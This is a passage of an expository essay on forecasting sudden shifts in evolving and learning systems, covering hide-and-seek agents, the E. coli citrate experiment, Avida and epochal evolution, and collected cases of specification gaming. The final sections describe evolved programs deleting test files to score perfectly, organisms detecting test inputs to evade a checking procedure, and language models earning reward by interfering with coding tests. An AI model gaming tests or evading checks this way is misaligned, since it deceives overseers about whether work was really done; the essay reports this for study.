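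AlphaStar's rating rose steadily, and OpenAI Five's rose with one bend in the curve. Baker and colleagues point out that a rating doesn't show whether agents improved by learning a new adaptation or by getting better at an old one. They proposed a set of skill tests instead, which gave mixed results.

The changes of strategy were visible in measurements of what the agents did, which for AlphaStar were counts of units. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Hiders moved and locked many more boxes before the search began once they were building forts, and ramps moved more during the search once seekers were using them. The number of locked boxes rose when hiders learned surf defence. Box surfing, which surprised the researchers most, only slightly increased box movement during the search.

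That small increase suggests that an unknown strategy would be hard to discover this way, since a seeker surfing across the arena on a box moves it as far as one dragging it across. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their movement count does not show direction, and they expect good statistics to become difficult and costly to design as environments grow. They also already knew the six stages when they explained the curves. The counts confirm the shifts well, but someone still had to watch the games to learn what the shifts were.

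### What anyone predicted

The published accounts of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five report no forecasts of when a particular strategy would appear, but the designers did anticipate broad kinds of change. DeepMind built exploiters because it expected the main agents to have weaknesses, and OpenAI kept past opponents because it expected agents to forget. Berner and colleagues also foresaw that agents would learn to avoid Roshan. These predictions were about learning in general and came from knowledge of the game and of earlier self-play systems.

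Before starting on Dota, OpenAI's researchers believed that planning over long periods would need fundamentally new methods. They were surprised when a scaled-up version of an existing method was enough.

In hide-and-seek, the OpenAI team had expected running, chasing and forts, and Quanta Magazine reports that none of the first four stages surprised them. Baker and colleagues write that they had expected the fourth, ramp defence, to be the last, but two more stages followed, the second of them some 350 million games later. OpenAI later said it had not known that the environment supported some of the strategies. The rule that made box surfing possible was in the simulator from the start, so a careful reader of the code might have found it, but a flat reward curve would not have revealed it.

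In a variant of hide-and-seek, the hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, but they never did. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders instead learned to push the still-frozen seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The researchers had penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase. The behaviour took half as much experience to appear without this penalty, and twice as much when the penalty applied throughout the game.

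In another variant, food appeared at changing places inside a central square, and the hiders did best if they built a fort around the whole square. They learned to do this after about 15 billion samples when the square's sides were one-sixth the length of the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were one-fifth. At one-quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, whereas extrapolating from the first two results would have predicted that they would build the large fort after more samples.

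## Twelve bacterial populations with steady fitness gains and one new ability

The Long-Term Evolution Experiment has run for longer than the game-playing projects and with more repetition. Richard Lenski began it in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all founded from a single ancestral strain, and researchers have kept them evolving separately under the same conditions for more than 70,000 generations. The bacteria's average fitness, the experiment's aggregate metric, has risen along a smooth curve. The most striking qualitative change occurred in only one of the twelve populations.

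### Transfers, frozen samples and competitions

Every day, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the supply of glucose limits growth. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so the samples work like checkpoints that researchers can thaw and grow again.

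Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) describe how they measure fitness in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. They mix an evolved sample with a reference strain, let them compete in the usual medium, and count both before and after. A harmless genetic marker gives the two strains colonies of different colours. Fitness is the evolved strain's growth rate divided by the reference strain's. If the reference strain multiplies 80-fold and the evolved one 120-fold, fitness is ln 120 / ln 80, or 1.09.

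This measure, like an Elo rating, puts every population on one scale, which makes sense only if competition results are transitive. In 2002, de Visser and Lenski ran hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population and found no significant departure from transitivity.

### A forecast of average fitness

In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the average fitness over 50,000 generations. Fitness *w* is relative to the ancestor, and *t* is the number of generations:

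Power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)⁰·⁰⁹⁵⁰

Saturating curve: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

Under the saturating curve, fitness can never exceed 1.70. The power law has no ceiling, but progress slows, and late in the experiment fitness rises by about 7 per cent each time the elapsed time doubles. The curves are still close at 60,000 generations, where the power law gives 1.72 and the saturating curve 1.65. Only after a million generations would they be far apart, at 2.25 and 1.70. When the researchers fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law predicted the later measurements well and the saturating curve consistently underestimated them.

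Lenski and colleagues then extended the test to 60,000 generations, with more than 1,100 new competitions involving nine of the populations. They used a strain from generation 40,000 as the reference, because small differences are easier to measure between strains of similar fitness.

| Generations | Gain under the saturating curve | Gain under the power law | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
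| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The power law predicted the gain much better than the saturating curve did, though its prediction was also too low. Over the full 20,000 generations, its shortfall is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.035). Both curves were fitted to data up to generation 50,000, so only the gain after that tests them on new data. Over that later period, chance could explain the power law's error (p = 0.08) but is unlikely to explain the saturating curve's (p = 0.002).

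Wiser and colleagues also derived a power law from a model in which fitness rises through separate beneficial mutations. Two effects slow the rise. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so the population loses some of those mutations, and a given mutation helps less in a cell that is already fit. The model predicted that populations with raised mutation rates would gain fitness faster, and they did.

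### Steps between the samples

Elena, Cooper and Lenski looked for the separate mutations in 1996. They measured average cell size, which had been growing along with fitness, in samples taken every 100 generations over one population's first 3,000 generations. Cell size stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. According to Scientific American, the group calculated that millions of mutations must have arisen in that time, but that very few raised fitness much. They attributed each jump to one of these rare mutations sweeping through the population.

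Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, identified one of these mutations in one of the twelve populations. It raised the ancestor's fitness by about 5 per cent and spread between generations 500 and 1,500. At that advantage, a mutation needs about 265 generations to go from 1 per cent of the cells to 99 per cent. Sampling every 100 generations will show it spreading, but sampling every 500 can miss the spread altogether. The mutation adds only 0.4 per cent to the average fitness of the twelve populations.

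Widely spaced measurements make any abrupt change look gradual. Critics objected that the jerky pattern came from measuring on too fine a scale, and that sparser samples would have shown gradual growth. They were right about the sparser samples, but that is no reason to doubt the jumps.

None of the other eleven populations acquired a mutation in that stretch of DNA, even after 20,000 generations. The populations' fitness rose along similar curves, but often through different mutations, so one could predict from the curve how much fitness would rise but not which mutations would raise it.

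### The population that began to eat citrate

The medium has also always contained citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose, for chemical reasons related to iron. *E. coli* can digest citrate but cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present, so this large supply of food went unused. Microbiologists use this inability to identify the species.

At about generation 33,127, the researchers noticed that one flask had turned unusually cloudy. Contamination by citrate-eating bacteria had caused this before, but these cells carried mutations found only in this population. To date the change, Blount's group tested 1,280 clones, each grown from a single cell, from frozen samples taken between generations 30,000 and 33,000 (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). No clone from generation 31,000 or earlier could grow on citrate. About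 0.5 per cent of cells could at generation 31,500, then 15 per cent at 32,000 and 19 per cent at 32,500. The share fell to 1.1 per cent at 33,000, but soon afterwards the population grew several-fold and citrate users took over.

The new ability had therefore existed for at least eight months before anyone noticed it. Counting the cells that had it would not have given a reliable forecast either, because their share fell from 19 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which would have suggested that they were dying out. Blount attributes the fall to a competing lineage, which had just gained a mutation that helped it grow on glucose. The exact shares are uncertain, because sequencing of whole samples put the entire lineage they belonged to at no more than about 5 per cent until generation 32,500.

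The first cells that could use citrate did so very poorly. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that the ability began with a duplicated stretch of DNA. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is normally inactive when oxygen is present. The duplication put a copy of the gene behind a genetic switch that is on in oxygen. When the researchers built this change into a cell that could not use citrate, it took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing slightly on citrate. In the evolution experiment, cells are transferred every 24 hours, before this growth would begin.

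Extra copies of the rearranged DNA made growth on citrate much stronger, and Blount and colleagues thought these could explain the population's expansion. Later work attributed the expansion mainly to a mutation that switched on a second transporter. The first transporter has to export a molecule such as succinate for each citrate it imports, and the second brings those molecules back into the cell.

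### Replays from the freezer

Citrate use may have taken more than 31,000 generations to evolve because it depended on a single, extremely rare mutation that was equally unlikely at any date. Or it may have required earlier mutations, in which case the chance would have risen once they were in place. Both explanations fit a single run, so Blount's group distinguished between them by thawing clones from different dates and letting them evolve again.

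In the first of three experiments, 72 populations went through the usual daily routine for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread huge numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the only food, then waited 59 days in one experiment and 45 in the other. The larger one tested about 40 trillion cells.

| Experiment | Replays | Replays from clones older than generation 20,000 | Replays that produced citrate users | Generations of the successful clones |
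| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily transfers | 72 | 12 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 40 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

All 17 successes came from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Across the three experiments, later clones succeeded significantly more often (p < 0.0001), although the largest experiment alone gave only p = 0.08. The evidence favours preparation over pure luck, but luck still mattered a great deal, since fewer than one replay in a hundred succeeded even among clones from generation 20,000 onwards.

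Blount and colleagues later sequenced clones from the population and found three lineages that had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones tested from the lineage that later used citrate had produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two. They infer at least two preparatory mutations, one before the lineages split and one only in the successful lineage.

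The preparation was in place some 11,000 generations, or four and a half years, before the first citrate users appeared. But Blount and colleagues know of no trait that identifies a prepared cell. Their only test was to wait and see whether its descendants began to use citrate, so this early precursor was almost impossible to detect.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object that the long wait is misleading about how much citrate use depends on history. In their earlier experiments, they had selected directly for growth on citrate and within about a hundred generations obtained bacteria that could use it. This is good evidence that the waiting time depends on the conditions, as the number of games needed for ramp defence did in hide-and-seek. It weakens the replay results less, because the replays compared early and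 late clones under the same conditions.

### When the first step paid

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested the preparation more directly. They inserted the switched-on transporter gene into cells from different dates and competed each altered strain against a matching strain without the gene. This first step raised fitness by about 2.2 per cent in the genetic background where citrate use arose. They expected a much smaller benefit in earlier cells, but it probably already raised fitness by about 1 per cent in the original ancestor, though that is close to the smallest difference such a test can detect.

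However, the step was harmful in 11 of 23 other clones from before citrate use evolved, and it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent in five of them. These cells took much longer to start growing. Their ancestors had adapted to glucose in ways that happened to block the evolution of citrate use.

Leon and colleagues also attribute the delay to competition. At first, mutations that improved growth on glucose were common and valuable, so a lineage with a 1 per cent advantage would soon lose to one with a 5 per cent advantage. According to the power law, average fitness rose by about 13 per cent in the first 500 generations, but by only about 0.15 per cent in the 500 generations after generation 31,000. Once the competition had eased, a weak citrate user had time to acquire the mutations that made it a strong one.

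The aggregate metric therefore carried some relevant information, because slightly useful novelties were more likely to survive as the fitness curve flattened. But it could not be used to predict which new ability would appear, or when. The other populations slowed down in much the same way, yet Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* that none of them could use citrate even after 70,000 generations.

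The first citrate users also had too little effect on average fitness to be noticed. If 0.5 per cent of the cells have a fitness advantage of 2.2 per cent, the population's average rises by about 0.01 per cent.

At least one helpful mutation spread for a reason unrelated to citrate in the medium. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traced it to the gene for an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. The mutation improved growth on acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release while they consume glucose, and it helped the first weak citrate users avoid extinction. Once strong citrate use had evolved, the mutation became harmful, and further mutations in the same gene reversed its effect.

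### The measurement that stopped working

Lenski and colleagues had to exclude three of the twelve populations when they tested their forecast. Two no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably. The third was the citrate-using population, for which the standard fitness measurement no longer made sense.

Blount mixed citrate users with non-users in seven different proportions and transferred the mixtures daily. Whatever the starting proportion, the non-users moved towards about 1 per cent of the cells. They compete better for glucose, so their share rises when it is below that level, and it falls when it is above. The fitness measured in a competition therefore depends on the starting proportions, and no single number describes either type. The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out, according to *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause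 of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015).

Measuring the fitness of citrate users against each other was not much easier. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues founded 24 new populations from citrate users and let them evolve for 2,500 generations. All the populations grew better by other measures, but their fitness scores varied widely between repeats, and some evolved clones appeared less fit than their ancestors.

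The researchers were right to leave out the three populations, and they said openly that they had done so. As a result, though, the smooth average leaves out the largest change in the experiment. It also leaves out another of the three populations, which had split into two types before generation 6,000, one of which feeds partly on what dead cells of the other leave behind.

Even when the measurement works, the ranking of strains can depend on the formula used. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare two measures based on the two strains' growth on a logarithmic scale. The experiment uses the ratio, and other laboratories use the difference. Suppose strain A multiplies 150-fold while the reference strain multiplies 50-fold, and strain B multiplies 320-fold while the reference multiplies 100-fold. A has the higher ratio (1.28 against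 1.25), but B has the larger difference (1.16 against 1.10). The rankings can disagree in this way when one strain also helps its competitor to grow.

The average also hides real differences between the populations. In the 2015 competitions, a typical pair differed in fitness by several per cent, and one population consistently lagged behind, with the lowest fitness and the smallest gain. A forecast of the average is therefore less reliable for any single population.

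### What a frozen copy allows

Blount (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, distinguishes experiments that run identical populations in parallel from those that give populations different histories and then the same conditions. The twelve flasks are a parallel experiment. Citrate use arose in only one of them, which shows that it is rare, but not whether that population was lucky or its earlier evolution had made the shift more likely. Restarting the population from samples frozen at different dates can show this, because it lets researchers estimate the chance of the shift from each date.

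A single training run shows when a shift happened but gives no such estimate. Researchers who save checkpoints could make the same comparison, though. In hide-and-seek, nothing new seemed to happen for about 270 million games before the seekers learned to ride on boxes. Researchers could restart many copies from early and late in that stretch and see whether the late copies learned to ride on boxes in fewer additional games. If they did, the agents had been changing in ways the reward curve did not show. If both groups took about equally long, the plateau was mostly a wait for a lucky discovery. Each copy would need the saved network, the stored opponents and the state of the learning algorithm, along with its own random seed.

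This would take a lot of compute. Blount's group needed 3,212 replays to get 17 successes, and each attempt at box surfing could take hundreds of millions of games. The group also ran all its replays after citrate use had appeared in the original population, so it knew to test each one for growth on citrate.

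## Digital organisms: long plateaus and short bursts

Self-copying computer programs, known as digital organisms, evolve much faster than bacteria, and the computer can record every ancestor. Richard Lenski, who began the bacterial experiment, and three colleagues used digital organisms to trace how a complex ability first appears. Theorists have used simpler evolving systems to calculate how long it takes for a population's next improvement to appear.

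### Programs that earn running time

According to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, Avida is the most widely used software for research on digital evolution. An organism in Avida is a loop of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds, which a simulated processor executes in order. Some instructions copy the loop, and copying errors produce mutations. Each newborn replaces either its parent or an organism in a neighbouring cell, so the population stays the same size and the fastest copiers spread.

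Copying takes running time, and organisms can earn more of it by computing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The only logic instruction is *nand*, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms must build every other function by combining *nand* with instructions that move data around. The two simplest functions each double an organism's speed, and the reward doubles with each extra *nand* that a function needs, so the hardest function, EQU, multiplies speed by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever its two input strings agree, which takes at least five *nand* operations, and an output with even one wrong bit earns no reward.

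### Where EQU came from

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started populations of 3,600 organisms from an ancestor that could copy itself but not compute anything. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Each population evolved for the equivalent of about 16,000 ancestral generations under one of three kinds of reward.

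| Functions that earned running time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, although they tried an average of 21.5 million genotypes, against 12.2 million in populations with all nine rewards. Their true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, but that is far below the 46 per cent seen with all nine rewards. The list of rewards, which was available before the runs began, was therefore a good guide to *whether* EQU would appear.

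None of the eight simpler functions was essential for evolving EQU. The parents of the first EQU organisms could perform between four and eight of them, but each function was missing from at least one parent. Testing whether a high count indicates that EQU is close would require the same count for the 27 populations that never evolved it.

In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first organism to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. The line of descent from the ancestor to that first organism included between 51 and 721 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. In one line that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, EQU appeared at step 111, in an organism with 60 instructions. Of these, 35 were needed for EQU, because replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed the ability. All but one of the 35 were already in place before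 step 111.

Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but one of their offspring acquired EQU at the next step. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that offspring, EQU disappeared. Halving the fitness of two organisms in a population of 3,600 lowers the average by about 0.03 per cent, so the change would have been too small to notice in the average. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

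*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) tested this more broadly by forbidding harmful mutations in some populations of digital organisms. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness. Art Covert, the lead researcher, later wrote that it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation will matter.

### Drifting across a plateau

In the late 1990s, Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell developed a theory of what they called epochal evolution, in which average fitness stays level for long periods and then rises in a short burst. In their theory, the population's genotypes keep changing during a plateau. Many genotypes have the same fitness, and single mutations connect them into a neutral network (unrelated to neural networks). The population drifts through this network until one member happens on a mutation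 that leads to a fitter network. The usual explanation for a plateau had been that the population was stuck on a local peak, surrounded by worse genotypes.

*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) illustrates this with 250 strings of 30 bits. Each string consists of three blocks of ten, and its fitness is the number of blocks that are all ones. About 1.07 billion strings have fitness 0, 3.14 million have fitness 1, 3,069 have fitness 2, and one has fitness 3. In every generation, the program copies strings in proportion to their fitness and flips each bit with probability 0.005. In the paper's example run, fitness 1 appeared around generation 20, fitness 2 around generation 60 and fitness 3 around generation 170. Between these jumps, the strings kept changing, but the average fitness fluctuated around a constant value.

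Plateaus require a population that is small compared with the number of possible genotypes. If there were more strings than genotypes, the best genotype would be present from the start, and average fitness would rise smoothly as it spread.

### How long a plateau lasts

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, derived a formula for the average length of a plateau. They used a version of the problem in which the blocks must be completed from left to right, and fitness is one plus the number of completed blocks. A plateau ends when a string at the current top level completes the next block and its descendants spread. The chance of this in one generation is approximately

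*M* × *P* × *a* × *s*

where *M* is the population size, *P* the share of strings at the top level, *a* the chance that mutation completes the next block when a string is copied, and *s* the chance that the improved string's descendants spread instead of dying out. The average length of the plateau is 1 divided by this chance.

The block size largely determines *a*. If a block has *K* bits and each flips with probability *q*, at least one flips with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ. There are 2ᴷ − 1 incomplete versions of the block, and the theory treats them as equally common, so

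*a* = (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ) / (2ᴷ − 1)

With ten-bit blocks and a mutation rate of 0.01, *a* is about 1 in 10,700. Each extra bit nearly doubles the length of a plateau, while doubling the population halves it.

The other two quantities fall as the search advances. *P* falls because mutation can break more blocks in a string that has completed more of them. *s* falls because going from fitness 1 to 2 is a larger relative gain than going from 3 to 4. The formula gives these values for a population of 150 and four blocks.

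| Blocks completed | Share at the top level | Chance that an improvement spreads | Average plateau, in generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 89 |
| 1 | 81% | 51% | 173 |
| 2 | 61% | 34% | 349 |
| 3 | 42% | not needed, as the search stops | 170 |

The predicted plateaus add up to 781 generations, or about 117,000 fitness evaluations. In simulations, the search took about 200,000 evaluations on average. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield ran 250 simulations per setting on four versions of the problem, and at the best mutation rates the formula's totals were 37 to 47 per cent too low. They attribute the error to the strings' recent common ancestry, which means that if one string is far from completing the next block, most of the others are too. The formula was better at predicting which mutation rate would make the search fastest.

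If the chance of a plateau ending is the same in every generation, the expected remaining wait does not depend on how long the plateau has already lasted. When the average length is 349 generations, the expected remaining wait is still 349 after 349 generations without a jump. Such a plateau has a 5 per cent chance of ending within 18 generations and a 5 per cent chance of lasting beyond 1,050. The total search time should therefore vary a great deal between identical runs. For this problem with a mutation rate of 0.014, the formula implies a standard deviation of about 58 per cent of the average. The sequel, *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search: Population-Size Dependent Theory*, reports a measured value of 53 per cent over 500 runs. The theory therefore predicts the spread of search times well, but its forecast for any one run remains very wide.

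### What the fitness distribution leaves out

During a plateau, the share of strings at each fitness level stays constant on average. Someone who knows the problem can use these shares to work out which plateau the population is on, but not how close it is to leaving. In the example above, a string with nine of the next ten bits right has the same fitness as one with none right. Copies of the string with nine right are about 100 times as likely to complete the block as copies of a typical string, so counting the correct bits would give a useful early warning. But that requires knowing in advance which bits matter.

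The best fitness in the population can give a short warning that a new genotype may spread. Improved strings often appear and die out several times before one takes hold, and the best fitness rises briefly each time. On the plateau with two completed blocks, about two improvements die out, on average, before one spreads. Each adds less than 0.01 to an average fitness of about 2.5, which is too little to notice. The best fitness cannot predict the discovery of a new genotype, because it rises only after that genotype has appeared.

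Which improvement comes next may also depend on chance. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen describe problems where a plateau has several exits, and taking one makes the others very hard to reach. In their 15-bit example, the first five bits can become all ones or all zeros. Either change raises fitness, but it determines which bits must change for the next improvement. Two populations with the same fitness distribution may therefore develop quite differently.

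Genetic diversity might be more informative than fitness about the timing of jumps. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of influenza A, in which the variety of genotypes expands before a strain that escapes human immunity takes over. This fits the theory, because a population starts each plateau clustered around the genotype that ended the last one and then spreads out. But it would also spread out during a very long plateau, so growing diversity is at best weak evidence about when a jump will come.

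### Higher average fitness without a fitter genotype

A population's average fitness can jump without any fitter genotype appearing. Wilke (2001), in *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*, studied strings that either die or reproduce at one fixed rate. Average fitness then depends on how many offspring survive mutation. Populations keep adapting on a plateau by gradually moving to regions of the neutral network where more mutations are harmless, which makes them more robust. In one of Wilke's examples, a typical living genotype has 13.3 harmless mutations out of a possible 20, but evolution raises the population's average to 14.1.

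Steps also appear when such regions are hard to reach from one another. Wilke divided a string into five blocks, of which only the first was active at the start. Activating each further block required setting three particular bits together, and gave the string more positions where mutations might be harmless. According to Wilke's formula, average fitness rises from 0.68 to 0.81 in four steps, while the best fitness stays at 1. Simulated populations fluctuated around the predicted levels and moved quickly between them. When activating a block required only two bits, the population moved to the highest level without intermediate plateaus.

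At high mutation rates, a population can switch to genotypes that reproduce more slowly but tolerate mutations better. Average fitness then rises while the fitness of the best organism falls. Wilke cites experiments in which this happened to digital organisms. But in most systems, Wilke expects a jump to come from a genotype that reproduces faster.

### Jumps in the logarithm of time

The formula for plateau length assumes a known arrangement of blocks. In *Evolution dynamics in terraced NK landscapes*, Sibani and Pedersen (1999) looked for a pattern that holds without this assumption. Each genome had 64 bits, and each bit's contribution to fitness was a random number that depended on that bit and *K* others. When *K* is 7 the landscape is fairly smooth, and when *K* is 31 a single mutation changes many contributions at once. They could also round fitness to a limited number of levels, which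 creates neutral networks.

They ran 80 populations of about 1,000 genomes per setting and counted the jumps in average fitness. On the rugged landscapes, the number of jumps roughly followed a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent random events), whose average grew as λ times the natural logarithm of time. The number of records in a series of independent random draws follows the same law with λ equal to 1. The fitted values of λ here ranged from 0.34 to 0.63.

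With λ at 0.5, a population that has evolved for 10,000 updates has a 29 per cent chance of another jump by update 20,000, and a 50 per cent chance by update 40,000. The chance of a jump at any given update falls steadily as the run gets older, whereas in the block problem it stays the same throughout a plateau. Fitting the wrong law to the early jumps will therefore give badly wrong estimates of the later waits.

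The law does not always hold, even within this family of landscapes. On the smoothest ones, successive waiting times were correlated and the jumps were more regular than under a Poisson distribution. Late in the runs, the improvements became too small to distinguish from the noise, and the count levelled off.

### Replays at every generation

Replays like those of the frozen bacteria can measure changes that don't show in the fitness curve. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) ran them from successive ancestors of Avida organisms that had evolved associative learning. The chance that learning would evolve again could rise suddenly with a single mutation that had seemed unimportant. In one case, a harmful mutation raised it by 64 percentage points, 26 steps before learning appeared. They could later work out how such mutations had helped, but found no obvious way to identify them as they arose.

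In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) made the same comparison with fitness at every generation. They evolved populations of 500 small programs to classify a number as small, large or neither. Fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases that the best program got right. Only three of 1,000 populations produced a perfect program within 200 generations. For each of these three, the researchers restarted evolution 100 times from every generation up to the solution and counted the successes.

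The first population got stuck at 75 per cent fitness in generation 28. In generation 39, its chance of success rose from 1 to 40 per cent, while its best fitness did not change. It found the solution in generation 75. In the second population, the chance of success rose from 5 to 62 per cent in generation 93, and fitness rose from 75 to 76 per cent. The population found the solution 27 generations later. The third population reached 99 per cent fitness without any lasting rise in its chance of success, which at one stage fell substantially. The decisive change came in generation 170, and the population found the solution in generation 172.

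So in one population the odds of finding a solution changed a lot while the fitness curve stayed flat, and in another the curve rose but the odds did not improve. These are only three runs on one easy problem, and the researchers chose them because they had succeeded, so they give no estimate of how often the odds jump in populations that go on to fail. The replays also gave only probabilities. For example, 60 of the 100 restarts from generation 39 of the first population never found a solution.

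Ferguson and Lalejini also rule out replays as a way of forecasting during a run, because measuring the odds takes longer than letting the original run finish. Measuring them for three populations took about 36,700 extra runs. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) point out that digital evolution is often fast enough for researchers to measure the range of possible outcomes instead of predicting it. That range shows what could have happened from a saved state.

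## Reports of exploited simulators and scoring rules

Ferguson and Lalejini could measure how a population's odds of finding a solution changed before it found one. People who report exploits seldom have such measurements. They usually notice an odd result, trace it to a flaw in a simulator or a scoring rule, fix the flaw and start again. Anything they publish about it is a case report.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers. Many describe exploits, while others describe parallels with biology or valid solutions that nobody expected.

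### Five cases from digital evolution

In an experiment on repairing faulty software, candidate programs scored higher the closer their output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared together. One candidate had deleted the stored files, and because the test gave full marks whenever they were missing, the other candidates got perfect scores too. The exploit therefore did not need to spread by inheritance before the scores rose.

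In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. A good score required a smooth stop that put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, so the nearly perfect solutions that appeared almost at once were a warning sign. These solutions applied forces too large for the simulator to store, and it recorded them as zero.

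Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. The first scoring rule measured how high a creature's centre of gravity got, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. Each was an extremely tall pole with a heavy top. It kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted as it fell, so the foot ended up high in the air.

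Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the EQU experiment, was trying to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he tested the mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs, but then organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by comparing each organism's copying rate with those of its ancestors while it ran.

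A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert. One player found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept awarding points. This raised the best known score for a program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The original developers had not known about the bug, but they had made a different version of the game.

In four of these cases, the researchers became suspicious because of the score, but only after the exploit was in use. The accounts include no measurements from the generations just before the exploit appeared. As with box surfing, reading the code beforehand might have revealed some of the flaws, but the Q\*bert bug had gone unnoticed through decades of play.

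A measure of variety can reveal a surprise that a best score would hide. In another of the anecdotes, researchers used MAP-Elites to find fast gaits for a six-legged robot, and sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty. When it filled, they watched the video and saw the robot walking upside down on its elbows. The solution was valid, and they noticed it because their grid happened to include a cell they thought impossible to fill.

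### How the collections came about

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection cannot show how often a run produces an exploit. The researchers think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they did select, but that is not an estimate of how often surprises occur.

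The choice also favours cases that make a good story. A creature that gains 2 per cent from a rounding error is unlikely to become an anecdote, even if such exploits are far more common than somersaulting poles. Many exploits also go unreported because researchers consider them a nuisance, so the true number could be much higher than the published one.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind maintains a public list of exploits in reinforcement learning and evolution. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase as their name for such exploits. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, explains that the list merges several older ones and includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. In one example from the discussion of the list, an agent practised a shooting game inside a simulation learned by a neural network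 and found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing at it.

The list received new submissions after it attracted attention. Its length therefore depends on publicity as well as on how many exploits occur, so a rising count is poor evidence that exploits are becoming more common.

### Exploits in training language models to write code

Developers often train language models on programming tasks by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. A model can then earn the reward by interfering with the tests or tailoring its answer to them.

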